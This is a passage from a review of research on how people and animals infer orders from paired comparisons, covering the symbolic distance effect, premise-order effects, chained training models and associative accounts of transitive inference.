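
Parkman argued in 1971 that people compare two digits by counting up silently until they reach the smaller one. This would explain why comparisons of small digits are faster, but not all of the effect of the gap between the digits. Moyer and Landauer (1973), in *Determinants of reaction time for digit inequality judgments*, reanalysed his data and found that it fitted their original account.

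Moyer then replaced the digits with names of animals. People decided that a horse is bigger than a roach faster than they decided that a horse is bigger than a sheep. Paivio extended this to other objects in 1975 and found that people were slower when the sizes of two pictured objects conflicted with their real sizes. They were not slower when the objects' names were printed in conflicting sizes.

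The animals differ both in rank and in actual size, and either difference could cause the distance effect. Moyer and Bayer separated the two in 1976 by teaching people nonsense syllables that each stood for one of four circles. One set of circles ran from 11 to 17 millimetres across and the other from 11 to 23. The ranks were the same in both sets, so people who remembered only the order should have been equally fast with each. People were faster with the wider set, whether they saw the circles or only the syllables, so they must have kept some record of size. They were also faster when the circles were further apart in rank, which Moyer and Bayer called the symbolic distance effect.

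### Orders learned from sentences

People who read that one animal is friendlier than another learn their order but not how much friendlier one is. In 1972, Potts had people read a paragraph of such sentences describing an order of four animals, then asked them whether further sentences were true or false. They were faster and more accurate on pairs further apart in the order than on adjacent pairs. This held even for people who had read only the adjacent pairs, and so had seen "A is friendlier than B" but never "A is friendlier than C".

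This is hard to explain if people answer by chaining, which means recalling the premises one after another when the question comes. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of remembering each premise and guesses when one is missing. They would be right on 95% of adjacent pairs, about 90% of pairs at distance 2, 86% at distance 3 and 83% at distance 4. They should also get slower with distance, because each further step means another premise to recall. Potts found instead that people were more accurate and faster at greater distances. He concluded that his readers had combined the sentences into a single line while they read, rather than storing them separately.

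With four items, though, every untaught pair contains an end item, as in the early tests on children. Carroll and Kammann (1977), in *The dependency of schema formation on type of verbal material*, repeated the experiment with five items. Thirty students read a paragraph about five kinds of planet, each warmer than the next, for as long as they liked. Half of them read the sentences in a jumbled order, which made no difference. All thirty then judged 20 sentences from memory, ten true and ten false, and repeated the whole procedure once.

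On the first round, the students correctly rejected 90% of the false sentences about distant pairs and 77% of those about adjacent pairs. They did almost equally well on true sentences about the two kinds of pair, at 88% and 87%. They also did at least as well on BD, the inferred pair without an end item, as on the studied pairs BC and CD. Over both rounds, they got 90% of true sentences about BD right in 2.8 seconds, compared with 87% in 3.0 seconds for BC and CD. These differences are small, and Carroll and Kammann reported no significance test for them, but chaining predicts that people will do clearly worse on BD.

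Trabasso, Riley and Wilson (1975) used six coloured sticks with children and adults. Six items give three untaught pairs without an end item, BD, CE and BE, and B and E are three steps apart. Both children and adults answered these pairs faster than the inner pairs they had been trained on, and answered BE fastest of all.

### Distance or the ends of the list

Potts thought that two things made distant pairs easy. One was the distance itself, and the other was that people remember the end items best, so they can accept any sentence that begins "A is warmer than" straight away. The students in Carroll and Kammann's experiment took these times, in seconds, to judge true sentences correctly:

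| Symbolic distance | Pair with A | Pairs without A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB 2.47 | BC 3.13, CD 2.85, DE 2.94 |
| 2 | AC 2.69 | BD 2.82, CE 2.90 |
| 3 | AD 2.38 | BE 2.90 |
| 4 | AE 2.78 | none |

Participants took 2.6 seconds on average for the four pairs with A and 2.9 for the other six. Within either column, distance has little consistent effect. Participants answered pairs ending in E no faster than BD. Potts had noticed the same difference between the two ends of the list in 1974 with six items, and suggested that almost everyone stores A as the first item but only some people store the last item as the last.

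The distance effect in a short list could be mostly an end effect. Psychologists had several explanations and disagreed about what people compare.

In the analog accounts, which build on Moyer and Landauer's idea, each item has a place on an internal scale, and a person reads that place more precisely the longer they take. A rough reading is enough to tell A from E, but C and D are so close that their rough readings overlap, so the person needs more time to tell them apart.

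Banks and his colleagues argued in 1976 that people compare digits by comparing verbal labels. In their account, a person first labels each digit "large" or "small", and higher digits are more likely to be labeled "large". For 2 and 8 the labels usually differ, and the person can answer at once. For 8 and 9 both labels are probably "large", so the person has to relabel the 9 as "larger", which takes time. Digits that are far apart get different labels more often, and this produces the distance effect.

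This account was attractive because it also explains the congruity effect, in which people pick the larger of 8 and 9 faster than the smaller, and the smaller of 1 and 2 faster than the larger. On Banks's account, someone who has labelled 8 and 9 "large" and "larger" has to convert the labels before saying which is smaller. Clark had found something similar in three-term problems, where people were slower when the question did not match the wording they had stored.

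Moyer and Bayer instead proposed that the congruity effect arises because people search the mental line inward from the end the question names. "Which is larger?" starts them at the large end, so they soon reach 8 and 9. Holyoak (1978), in *Comparative Judgments with Numerical Reference Points*, objected that the effect also appears when no item is repeated. In that case, people have not learned a list to search.

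Holyoak showed that an analog account can also explain congruity, if people judge how far each item is from the end named in the question. In his model, response time depends on the ratio of the shorter distance to the longer one. Items 2 and 3 steps from the end have a ratio of .67. Items 3 and 4 steps away have a ratio of .75 and take longer to compare, which produces the congruity effect. Items 2 and 4 steps away have a ratio of .50 and take less time, which produces the distance effect. For digits, the model also needs the assumption that high numbers feel closer together than low ones, because people compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9 even when they have to pick the larger.

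He tested the model by naming a reference digit and asking which of two other digits was closer to it. In three experiments, response times followed the ratio. In two more, he found evidence that people can change their method to suit the task, so the ratio does not describe every comparison.

### Longer lists

A five-item list is too short to separate distance from position, because every pair at distance 3 or 4 contains an end item. Woocher, Glass and Holyoak used a much longer list in 1978. In *Semantic categorization in a linear order problem* (1979), Pliske and Smith taught people two lists of eight occupations ordered by height, then told them that everyone on one list was taller than everyone on the other, making a single list of 16. Some participants also spent about 15 minutes sorting the occupations into "tall" and "short" halves as fast as they could.

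People were faster on distant pairs, but they were also faster near the ends of the list when the distance was the same. A pair's nearness to the ends explained 45% of the variation in response times, and distance explained a small but statistically significant part of the rest. Participants who had practised sorting the occupations into halves were no faster on pairs with one occupation from each half, although comparing labels should have made them faster on those pairs.

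Woocher and his colleagues concluded that people find positions in the middle of a list harder to tell apart than positions near the ends, a view called positional discriminability. Memory researchers already knew that people who memorise a list have most trouble with its middle. If so, much of the distance effect would arise because widely separated items are near the ends of the list. In a list of 16, two items 12 steps apart must include one of the first four and one of the last four, while neighbours can both be in the middle.

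The same people also had to say whether two occupations were next to each other in the list, and again they were faster near the ends. Knowing that the first occupation is the tallest isn't enough to judge whether the other one is next to it, so Potts's shortcut can't fully explain the advantage of the ends.

Pliske and Smith found that response times fell with distance even after they removed every pair with an end item. They gave students a list of 12 names in order of intelligence, six male and six female, to memorise at home. They analysed the times of 22 students, who each compared all 66 pairs twice. When they held distance constant, times were longest for pairs in the middle of the list. When they held the position of the cleverer person constant, students still compared distant pairs faster. As with the 16-item list, distance explained a small but significant share of the variation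 in times after they accounted for position.

For half the students, the names were in blocks, so that all the men were cleverer than all the women or the reverse. These students took 0.98 seconds to compare a man with a woman and 1.78 seconds to compare two people of the same sex. Distance had no effect on their comparisons of a man with a woman. When the names were mixed, both kinds of pair took about 1.75 seconds. The students seem to have used a familiar label, in this case sex, when it settled the question, and compared positions in the order only when it didn't. The occupations had no familiar label, only one that the experimenters had taught for 15 minutes.

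Kosslyn and colleagues found in 1977 that, after enough practice, people can use taught labels to compare sizes. They taught people the sizes of six stick men and which three counted as "large". After moderate practice, distance affected all comparisons, but after much more practice it affected only comparisons between two large or two small figures.

Pliske and Smith's students memorised the whole list in order, so they had no premises to combine, but they still showed the distance effect. The effect is therefore evidence that a person has an order in memory and reads from it, but it can't show whether they inferred the order from pairs or learned it by rote.

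In 1981, Holyoak and Patterson tested people on an order they did not have to learn. They briefly showed people a row of six coloured lines and asked which of two was further left, or further right. The response times showed a distance effect, a congruity effect and slow answers for lines in the middle of the row, much as with memorised orders. Holyoak and Patterson took this as support for positional discriminability and against a search inward from the ends. They proposed that people use the same basic process to judge order in perception and in memory.

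None of this proved that the mental line is spatial, because any memory that keeps the items in order, with the middle positions less distinct, would produce the same response times. Better evidence came much later from the seven experiments in *Spatial processes in linear ordering*, where people learned orders from adjacent pairs and answered faster when the higher-ranked item of a test pair appeared on the left or at the top. Screen position should not affect people who remember only a list of ranks.

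### When the effect disappears or reverses

If the distance effect occurs because people arrange the items in a mental line, it should disappear when they have no such line to use. Carroll and Kammann tested this with an "open book" version of their planets task. They gave 26 schoolgirls the paragraph and the test sentences on the same page, with no time limit. The girls got every true sentence about an adjacent pair right, but only 85% of those about distant pairs. For false sentences, they scored 95% on adjacent pairs and 81% on distant pairs. They could find the adjacent pairs in the text but had to work out the rest, so they did worse on the pairs that people find easier from memory. The task is similar for a language model that has the premises in its prompt.

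A second exception came from sentences such as "all As are Bs". This relation is transitive, but Frase had reported in 1969 that people recognised distant pairs less well than adjacent ones. Carroll and Kammann gave another 30 students a paragraph that used this relation to describe the same planets. On the first round, the students judged 87% of true sentences correctly for adjacent pairs and 72% for distant pairs. For false sentences, they did better on distant pairs (80%) than on adjacent ones (55%). The false sentences were the true ones reversed, such as "all Bs are As", and the students often accepted them when the two terms had appeared together in the text.

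People who take "all As are Bs" to mean that all Bs are also As have no consistent order to put on a line. Griggs found that the usual distance effect returned when he gave specific examples to prevent this mistake. Carroll and Kammann had only warned their students against it and let them practise, which wasn't enough.

In 2004, Sedek and von Hecker reported that the distance effect reversed in some people. They taught adjacent pairs to people with symptoms of depression too mild for a clinical diagnosis, and to people without such symptoms. People without symptoms were more accurate on distant pairs, as usual. Those with symptoms were less accurate the further apart the items were, although their response times did not show a matching reversal. Sedek and von Hecker suggested that depressed mood makes it hard to combine the pairs during learning, so people have to chain them together when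 they are asked the question.

von Hecker, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Mental representation of equivalence and order*, got a reversal by changing the relation. They showed 70 people pairs of names joined by "is from the same city as". Five of the names formed a chain (A with B, B with C and so on) and four more formed two separate pairs. Each pair appeared four times for four seconds. People then saw two names and said whether they came from the same city. In another experiment, 41 people learned similar chains with "is older than" and "is less old than", and then chose the older of two people. The table gives results for pairs within a chain.

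| Symbolic distance | Same city: correct | Same city: time (s) | Older: correct | Older: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 1.51 | 77% | 1.66 |
| 2 | 71% | 1.59 | 77% | 1.72 |
| 3 | 70% | 1.67 | 78% | 1.63 |
| 4 | 67% | 1.59 | 84% | 1.54 |

Von Hecker and colleagues suggest that "older than" lets people arrange the names by age, a dimension they already know, whereas coming from the same city gives them no reason to put one name before another. In their account, people therefore remember the same-city pairs separately and link them when asked, and each link adds a chance of error. Researchers who train people to match arbitrary symbols had reported a similar decline, which they call the nodal distance effect.

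The accuracy figures for "older than" don't fit this account neatly, because nearly all of the rise comes at distance 4, where the only pair is AE, the two end items. The times support it better, because they fall at each step from distance 2 to distance 4. For the same-city relation, the times did not rise steadily, and when von Hecker and colleagues added a sixth name so that A and E were no longer the two end items, accuracy fell again but the times stayed flat.

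The two tasks also require different answers. When asked "Same or different?", people may lean towards "different" if two names seem unconnected, as names far apart in a chain might because they never appeared together. Carroll and Kammann's students showed this kind of bias, calling more sentences false as the terms got further apart. The 2023 paper could not rule out a similar possibility, raised by a reviewer, that distant names might simply seem less alike.

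Their clearest evidence for chaining is an experiment in which 21 people saw each city's names in a separate colour during learning, while 23 people saw all the names in white. Accuracy on inferred pairs was about 75% at every distance for the group with colours, but fell from 92% at distance 2 to 84% at distance 4 for the other group. People who remember that two names were both blue can tell that they belong to the same city without following the links between them. But the group with colours was also less accurate overall, and with so few people a small distance effect could have gone unnoticed.

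## How the premise-order effect was found, 1975 to 1984

People find it easier to put four items in order from "A over B, B over C, C over D" than from "C over D, A over B, B over C", although the premises are the same. Sternberg had found only small effects of premise order in problems with two premises. In 1975, Kirk Smith and Paul Foos reported an effect on longer problems, and over the next few years they and their colleagues tried to find out what causes it.

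Their participants saw or heard pairs of neighbouring digits or letters and then wrote out the whole string, instead of answering questions about pairs. For example, the right answer for 75, 27 and 58 is 2758. People can do this by joining matching ends, as in dominoes, without thinking about what relation the pairs stand for. The task is therefore a good test of how people build an order, but a weaker test of whether they understand that the relation is transitive.

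### Fitting each pair into a string

Smith and Foos published a model of the process in 1976 with Mark Sabol and Barbee Mynatt. In the model, people keep a string of items in mind and try to fit each new pair into it as it arrives. *The role of memory in the construction of linear orderings* (Foos and Sabol, 1981) describes the model and tests it further.

Suppose the first pair is GB, meaning that G comes before B. If the next pair is BX, the person adds X to the end to get GBX. If the next pair is LG, the person adds L to the beginning to get LGB. BX and LG are both match pairs, because each contains one old letter and one new one. In the model, adding to the beginning is harder than adding to the end.

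Suppose that XL comes after GB. This is a non-match pair because both letters are new. The person has to store it next to the first pair with a marker for the gap, which Foos and Sabol write as a hyphen (GB-XL). A match pair adds one item to memory, but a non-match pair adds two, and the person also has to keep the two pairs separate.

The person can join the pieces only when a pair arrives that contains one letter from each, which Foos and Sabol call a double match. If that pair is BX, the pieces are already in the right order, and the person only has to drop the marker to get GBXL. If it is LG, the pieces are in the wrong order, so the person has to move XL in front of GB to get XLGB. The model therefore has two ways of adding an item, two kinds of double match, and the separate storage of a non-match pair.

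Whether someone has to reorder the pieces depends only on the sequence of the premises. The three premises behind the order ABCD can come in six sequences, and the model gives these steps for each:

| Sequence | Held after two premises | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| AB, BC, CD | ABC | add to end, add to end |
| BC, CD, AB | BCD | add to end, add to beginning |
| BC, AB, CD | ABC | add to beginning, add to end |
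| CD, BC, AB | BCD | add to beginning, add to beginning |
| AB, CD, BC | AB-CD | store separately, join |
| CD, AB, BC | CD-AB | store separately, reorder and join |

### Building the order or recalling the pairs

Researchers had to rule out a simpler explanation, that people might store the pairs as they come and build the string only at the end. They would then have to remember a run of items with repeats, such as ABBCCD or CDABBC, and Wickelgren had shown in 1965 that some patterns of repetition are easier to remember than others. On this account, the order of the pairs affects only how well people remember them, and anyone who remembers them can work out the string.

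Foos and Sabol had 40 psychology students listen to pairs of digits, one pair every three seconds. Four pairs made up a five-digit order, and the students had 15 seconds to write their answer. They had to write the whole order in one session and only the pairs they had heard in the other, the recall session. They heard the same six sequences in both sessions, three times each, and half the students did the recall session first. In the table, the correct order is always ABCDE.

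| Sequence | Steps after the first pair | Whole order correct | All pairs recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BC, CD, DE | all added to end | 81% | 52% |
| DE, CD, BC, AB | all added to beginning | 33% | 39% |
| AB, CD, DE, BC | non-match, no reordering | 48% | 41% |
| AB, DE, CD, BC | non-match, no reordering | 33% | 38% |
| CD, DE, AB, BC | non-match, reordering | 18% | 55% |
| DE, CD, AB, BC | non-match, reordering | 23% | 44% |

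The last two columns do not rise and fall together, which is evidence against the memory account because the students heard the same sequences in both sessions. They built the order correctly 57% of the time when there was no non-match pair and 30% of the time when there was one, but they recalled the pairs about equally well, at 46% and 44%. None of the differences among the six sequences in the recall session was statistically significant. The sequence with the fewest correct orders, at 18%, had the highest recall score, at 55%. Foos and Sabol concluded that the difficulty arises while people are building the order.

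The sequence CD, DE, AB, BC also suggests that trying to build a single order as the pairs arrive can do harm. The students might have done better to memorise the four pairs separately and join them afterwards, assuming 15 seconds was long enough. With AB, BC, CD, DE, building the order along the way worked better, probably because a finished order has five digits to remember and the four pairs have eight.

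A sequence was not always easy when each pair shared an item with the one before it. Every pair after the first does so in DE, CD, BC, AB, but the students got it right no more often than AB, DE, CD, BC, where DE is a non-match pair because it shares no item with AB. The direction in which the string grew mattered at least as much as whether it had a gap. Sorting premises only into "ordered" and "scrambled" can therefore be misleading, because an ordered list that runs backwards may be as hard as a scrambled one.

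### Leaving the pairs on the screen

The recall session showed that poor memory for the pairs could not explain the effect, but memory could still play a part in building the order. Foos and Sabol therefore ran a second experiment in which 32 students saw pairs of consonants on a computer screen and had to write out a six-letter order. A new pair appeared every three seconds. In one condition it replaced the previous pair, and in the other all the pairs stayed on the screen until three seconds after the last one appeared. The screen then went blank and the students wrote their answer.

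Leaving the pairs in view should help if a non-match pair is hard because it adds to memory load, but should make no difference if adding to the beginning of a string is hard in itself. The table gives the share of correct orders for four of the twelve sequences and the average for the ten that contained a non-match pair.

| Sequence | One pair at a time | Pairs left on screen |
|---|---|---|
| AB, BC, CD, DE, EF (all added to end) | 60% | 60% |
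| EF, DE, CD, BC, AB (all added to beginning) | 30% | 30% |
| AB, CD, EF, BC, DE (two gaps, no reordering) | 28% | 46% |
| EF, CD, AB, DE, BC (two gaps, both need reordering) | 3% | 7% |
| Average of the ten sequences with a non-match pair | 15% | 22% |

Both predictions held. The students gained nothing from the longer display when every pair matched, and they gained most on the sequence that had gaps but needed no reordering. With the pairs in view, they did about as well on that sequence as the average for the two sequences without gaps. Memory load seems to explain much of the trouble with gaps but little of the trouble with reordering. The students built the worst sequence correctly on only about 4 of 128 attempts with one pair at a time, and on about 9 with the pairs in view.

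The students' errors also suggested that they were building the string as they went. They rarely got the first pair wrong under either display, as one would expect if they kept repeating a partial string that began with it. Someone who waited for the last pair before starting would have less reason to remember the first one best.

Foos and Sabol then tried to find out why reordering is so hard. One possible reason was that it takes spare memory, in which case people should do worse if the string is already long when the non-match pair arrives. But the students did about equally badly whether that pair came after one, two or three others (18%, 14% and 19% correct when pairs were presented one at a time).

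The time spent rehearsing a broken string did seem to matter. Someone who silently repeats GB-XL may soon forget the gap and repeat GBXL instead. If the next pair is BX, this does no harm, because B does come just before X. If the next pair is LG, the letters form a circle, with G leading to B, B to X, X to L and L back to G. One of the links must be false, but the person no longer knows which, so LGBX, BXLG and XLGB all look possible.

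To test this, Foos and Sabol used sequences in which the same letter stood just before the gap for one, two or three rehearsals. With one pair at a time, the share of correct orders fell from 24% to 13% to 6%. In a similar set of sequences, the letter before the gap changed at each step, so the false link had less chance to form. The shares there were 19%, 11% and 13%, and the decline was not statistically significant. They took this to mean that the cause is people losing track of where the gap is, not simple forgetting over time. The contrast is suggestive, but accuracy fell at first in both sets, and the students got fewer than one answer in four right in all of these conditions. The evidence is firmer for the effects of non-match pairs, direction and reordering, which appeared in both experiments and in the 1976 work.

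The display also helps explain why Carroll and Kammann found no effect when they jumbled the sentences in their paragraph about planets. Their students could read for as long as they liked, so they could choose where to start and go back to fill a gap. Foos and Sabol's students saw the full set of pairs for only three seconds. A bad order seems to hurt people most when the experimenter sets the pace and they have to combine the premises as they arrive. In 1984 Foos instead increased the load on memory, and people again did better when successive pairs overlapped.

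### Study times and spatial descriptions

If the model's steps are real, people who set their own pace should spend longer on pairs that need more work. In *On the time required to construct a simple linear order*, Smith and Mynatt (1977) let people study each pair of digits or two-syllable words for as long as they needed. Their study times reflected the same five processes that Foos and his colleagues had proposed to explain errors.

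People also took longer to recognise a non-match pair with words than with digits. Someone who finds a shared item can stop looking, but to be sure that a pair is entirely new, a person has to check it against everything in the string. If each check takes longer for a word, the whole search takes longer too. Smith and Mynatt concluded that people probably search the whole string.

In a second study published the same year, Mynatt and Smith had people study sentences. Foos and Sabol cite it for the finding that how people represent the order affects which pairs they find hard. The typical participant silently repeats the string and finds a pair that requires reordering harder than one that confirms the stored sequence. The model describes people who recite the string, and those who picture the items in a row may not find the same steps difficult.

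In a 1982 study, Kate Ehrlich and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people three sentences about where four objects were and asked them to draw the layout. A continuous description might be "The cup is left of the plate. The plate is in front of the jug. The jug is left of the bowl." In a discontinuous description, the first two sentences have no object in common, and the third connects them. People drew the layout less accurately after discontinuous descriptions.

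Ehrlich and Johnson-Laird also used an intermediate order, in which the middle sentence of the chain came first and each later sentence added an object at one end or the other. People found this about as easy as the fully continuous order, whereas Foos and Sabol found that people did much worse when they had to add to the beginning of a string. This is probably because people recite a string in one direction, so a new first item disrupts it, but they can add an object to either side of a picture. A gap made both tasks harder.

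### Children and patients

Some later experiments removed most of the memory load by letting people arrange cards while they received the premises. Halford (1984) and Andrews and Halford (1998) found that preschool children ranked the items more accurately when each premise shared an item with the one before it than when the premises came in random order. When a premise shares an item with the previous one, the child can place one new card next to a card already on the table. In a random order, the child may have to hold two premises in mind at once.

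Psychologists call this second operation relational integration, and some think it depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In *A System for Relational Reasoning in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Waltz, Knowlton and colleagues (1999) compared patients with damage there and patients with damage to the anterior temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. The two groups had similar IQs. Patients with prefrontal damage could rank the cards when the premises came in a chain, but failed badly when the order was scrambled and they had to combine premises. They had the same trouble on an inductive reasoning task. Patients with temporal damage combined relations normally.

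The pattern reversed on tests of memory for events and general knowledge, where the prefrontal patients did better than the temporal patients. This makes it hard to argue that the prefrontal patients had more severe damage, or that they failed because they had forgotten the premises. But the result separates relational integration from long-term memory, whereas Foos and Sabol's explanation concerned the short-term load of holding two pieces at once. Patients with good long-term memory may still be unable to hold two premises in mind for a few seconds.

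Researchers also disagree about which part of the brain matters for transitive inference. Waechter, Goel and colleagues, in *Transitive inference reasoning is impaired by focal lesions in parietal cortex*, report that patients with damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, had trouble with it, while patients with damage to the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex did not. Xu and colleagues' brain scans also suggested that the parietal cortex is involved. The two studies of patients do not necessarily contradict each other, because the rostrolateral region is only one part of the prefrontal cortex, but they make it doubtful that people need that region to combine premises.

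### Chained training over many trials

All of these problems had only a few premises and took seconds or minutes. Douglas Markant, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, asked whether premise order also matters when people learn a longer ranking over many trials. He calls a premise order chained when each premise overlaps with the one before it.

*Navigating the "chain of command"* (Markant, 2019) reports an experiment on whether people would choose such a sequence for themselves. In it, 100 students learned who reported to whom at two nine-person companies. On each trial they saw two faces, one of which was selected, and they learned who that person's direct supervisor was. The students made the selection for one company, and the computer did for the other. When students chose, they picked the person closer in rank to their last choice 56% of the time. The preference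 was strongest when that person was the supervisor they had just learned about, which continues the chain upwards.

The students also remembered more about the company for which they made the choices. They got 74% of its test pairs right, against 71% for the other company, and the gap was wider among those who came back about a week later (73% against 65%). These figures exclude pairs that contained someone at the very top or bottom. But only students who scored well on a test of working memory benefited from choosing, and those who chained more did not score reliably higher. The students therefore had a mild preference for chaining, but the experiment does not show that chaining helped them.

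In 2020 Markant found that the sequences people chose also worked better than random ones when he gave them to other learners. But those sequences might also have differed from random ones in other ways, such as how often each premise came up. In *Modeling the effect of chained study in transitive inference* (2022), Markant removed these differences by showing two groups each premise equally often and with the same spacing between repetitions. Both groups learned the hierarchy of one nine-person company from eight premises. One group saw the premises in a chain (A reports to B, B reports to C, and so on). The other group saw A and B, C and D, E and F, G and H, and only then B and C, so that successive premises never overlapped.

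Training continued until a participant had chosen correctly on every premise twice within one block, up to ten blocks. Participants then solved some arithmetic problems, judged all 36 possible pairs twice, and put the nine faces in order. Three of the 44 participants never met the training criterion, which left 41.

| | Chained | Not overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Premises correct | 93% | 83% |
| Inferred pairs correct | 94% | 77% |
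| Faces placed at the right rank | 90% | 58% |

The two groups needed a similar number of blocks to master the premises, so the difference showed up mainly after training. Accuracy on inferred pairs rose with distance in both groups, which suggests that even the group without chains had arranged the people in some sort of line. That group placed the top and bottom people well and made most of its mistakes in the middle. The comparison is less clean than Foos and Sabol's in that the group without chains also remembered the premises less well on the final test, which may account for part of the gap on inferred pairs.

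Markant then looked for a model that would produce the difference without any special rules for non-match pairs. He used a particle filter, a method that keeps a limited number of guesses about the whole order and revises them after every premise. Each guess, or particle, gives all nine people a position on a line. When the learner sees that A ranks below B, the simpler version of the model scores each guess with the formula

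1 / (1 + e^−(position of B − position of A))

A guess that puts B two units above A scores 0.88, and one that puts B two units below scores 0.12. The model then draws a new set of guesses from the old ones, favouring high scores, so the first guess is about seven times as likely to be drawn as the second. Finally, it shifts every position slightly at random, which acts partly as forgetting and partly as a way to try new arrangements. A second version adds a large bonus for guesses that put nobody between A and B, because the participants knew that each premise named a direct supervisor.

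With few guesses, both versions did better on chained premises. Markant's explanation is that several trials pass between A–B and B–C when premises don't overlap, and by then the random shifts may have swapped A and B in some guesses. In a chain, B–C comes before this can happen. The advantage was largest with about 40 guesses and vanished with 1,000. He takes this as a sign that limited capacity causes the effect, but with 1,000 guesses the model was nearly perfect on both kinds of sequence, so there was little room for a difference.

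He also tried a model based on the Elo chess rating system. It keeps a single score for each person, and after each premise it raises the supervisor's score and lowers the subordinate's, with larger changes if the premise was surprising. This model showed almost no benefit from chaining. Keeping several guesses about the whole order, and losing some of the good ones, seems to matter for the result.

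The particle filter reproduced the advantage of chains and the distance effect, but it underestimated how well people remembered the premises. It also cannot explain the difference Foos and Sabol found between adding to the end and adding to the beginning of a string. The formula gives the same scores if every position is flipped from high to low, so the model should learn a chain equally well in either direction. Markant's experiment could not test this, because the chains ran upwards in some blocks and downwards in others. The difficulty of adding to the beginning may be specific to reciting strings, while the difficulty caused by a gap is more general.

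The participants in these studies knew that they were learning an order, but Markant (2021), in *Chained study and the discovery of relational structure*, used a trained-pair task in which some participants did not know this. The analysis covered 205 people, who played a card game with six cards in a hidden ranking. In each pair of neighbouring cards, the higher one hid a reward. Some participants were told at the start that the cards had ranks, and the rest were told only that they had to find the right card in each pair. The pairs came in a mixed sequence, in a chain, or in a sequence that the participants controlled.

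Among people who did not know about the ranking, those who saw a chain learned the relations better and were the most likely to realise that the cards formed an order. They also did better than those who controlled the sequence. Markant had predicted this kind of effect because each middle card wins in one pair and loses in another, and people who see those pairs in succession are more likely to notice the pattern. For this reason, some researchers studying learning without awareness had kept chained pairs to a minimum. Others had suspected that differences in chaining were why laboratories disagreed about how often people discover the order.

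## Learning an order from feedback: people, animals and neural networks

Some of Markant's card players learned to pick the right cards without knowing that the cards had ranks. Animals, which can't be told about a ranking, can do this too. Jensen and colleagues credit the first report of this to McGonigle and Chalmers, who in 1977 trained squirrel monkeys on the four adjacent pairs of a five-item list and then tested them on all ten pairs. The monkeys chose the right item in untrained pairs about as often as 4-year-old children do.

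Wright and Howells noted that almost every kind of animal tested since then has passed too. Animals also tend to show the distance effect and the end-item effect (better performance on pairs containing the first or last item of the list). Either many animals can reason about order, or the task does not require reasoning.

The second reading is easy to defend for three-item lists because choosing A has always earned the animal a reward and choosing C never has (Allen, 2006). The dispute about animals, like the one about children, has therefore centred on B and D.

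### Item values

In the associative account, an animal gives each item a value based on the rewards that followed it, and picks the item with the higher value. In the simplest version, the value is the fraction of an item's appearances in which the animal chose it and was rewarded. Suppose an animal sees the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE equally often and always chooses correctly. A is right every time it appears and E never is, so their values are 1 and 0. B is right against C and wrong against A, so its value is 0.5, and the same is true of C and D. These values give the right answer for seven of the ten possible pairs and a tie for BC, CD and BD. This version therefore can't explain why animals choose B over D, or how they learned the training pairs BC and CD.

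In 1991 von Fersen and colleagues proposed a remedy, value transfer theory, in which some of the value of the correct item in a pair passes to the incorrect one. If a fifth of it passes, B gains 0.2 from A and ends at 0.70, C gains a fifth of B's value and ends at 0.64, and D ends at 0.63. B's value is now slightly higher than D's. The theory relies on A having more value than the other items. But in 1997 Weaver, Steirn and Zentall rewarded pigeons only half the time for choosing the end items, and the birds still chose transitively.

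Other models add a memory for each pair, so that B has one value in general and another when it appears with C. This helps with the training pairs but not with B and D, because the animal has never seen them together.

Michael Frank and his colleagues gave a different reason why B ends up above D. An animal can get AB right just by learning that A is always correct, so it does not need to learn that B is bad, but it does need to learn that B is good to get BC right. Similarly, it can get DE right by learning that E is always wrong, so it does not need to learn that D is good, but it does need to learn that D is bad to get CD right. B ends up with a positive value and D with a negative one, although both earned rewards equally often. This account assumes that animals learn from their errors and stop adjusting once they get a pair right.

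### Overtraining one pair

If animals store a value for each item, rewarding one item far more often than the rest should be able to mislead them. In 2012, Lazareva and Wasserman tested this by training pigeons on all four adjacent pairs of a five-item list, then giving them hundreds of extra trials with D and E, in which D was always right. The birds still preferred B to D, as did birds without the extra trials. They also simulated several associative models, which either performed at chance or favoured D after the extra trials.

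Jensen and colleagues put the extra trials at the start. Their monkeys first saw only the last two items of a seven-item list, F and G, for 40 trials. They then had 300 trials with the adjacent pairs and every other pair that included F or G, followed by 420 trials with all 21 pairs. The students did half as many trials in each phase. A learner that credits F for every reward should have strongly preferred F after the first phase, which would be wrong against any of the other five items.

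The students favoured F when it first appeared with a new picture, but they lost this bias very quickly. The monkeys learned to expect that a new picture would beat F. They had done such tasks before, and each learned between 20 and 76 lists in this experiment, always with new pictures. Their expectation can't have come from rewards for those pictures, so it must reflect something they had learned about how the task works. Jensen and colleagues concluded that both species form a representation of the list. They acknowledge that the design had no separate test of untaught pairs, because every trial gave feedback.

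*Reward associations do not explain transitive inference* describes an experiment in which researchers set the reward amounts so that a monkey seeking the largest expected reward would choose against the list order. The monkeys learned to follow the order anyway.

Jensen and several co-workers had already proposed a model, Betasort, that is less easily distorted by repeated rewards. It gives each item a position on a scale and tracks how uncertain that position is. After a correct choice, it reduces the uncertainty of the items' current positions instead of raising the winner, so a long run of rewards for F does not push F to the top. After a wrong choice, it moves the two items and also adjusts items that were not on the screen, according to where they lie relative to those two. Betasort still assigns values to items, but the values are positions in an order, not totals of past reward.

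### People who do not know there is an order

Frank and his colleagues tested whether people could also choose transitively without reasoning. In *When logic fails* (2005), they trained people on the five adjacent pairs of a six-item list and kept them from noticing that the items formed an order. The participants still made transitive choices, which the researchers attributed to the kind of simple associative learning that others had proposed for animals.

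Choices on particular pairs support the associative models. *When Memory Fails, Intuition Reigns* (Frank, O'Reilly and Curran, 2006) reports that rats trained on six-item lists perform at chance on BD but do better on BE, and that people who are unaware of the order show the same pattern. Someone who had worked out the order should get both pairs right. Associative models predict the difference because E, unlike D, is next to F, the item that always loses.

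The 2006 paper reports the experiment with midazolam, the sedative that impairs conscious memory. Frank and colleagues thought that two brain systems learn such pairs at the same time: the hippocampus quickly memorises each pair as a unit, while the basal ganglia gradually attach a value to each item. If the two systems compete, a drug that suppresses the hippocampus should make people rely more on item values and so do better on untaught pairs.

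The experimenters tested 23 people, each in one session on midazolam and one on salt water. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which substance was given in which session. Each person did the transitive task in only one session, so just 11 or 12 people did it on each substance. They practiced choosing between Japanese characters in the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE until they were right at least 75% of the time, and nobody told them that the characters had an order. The experimenters then tested them on AE and BD without feedback.

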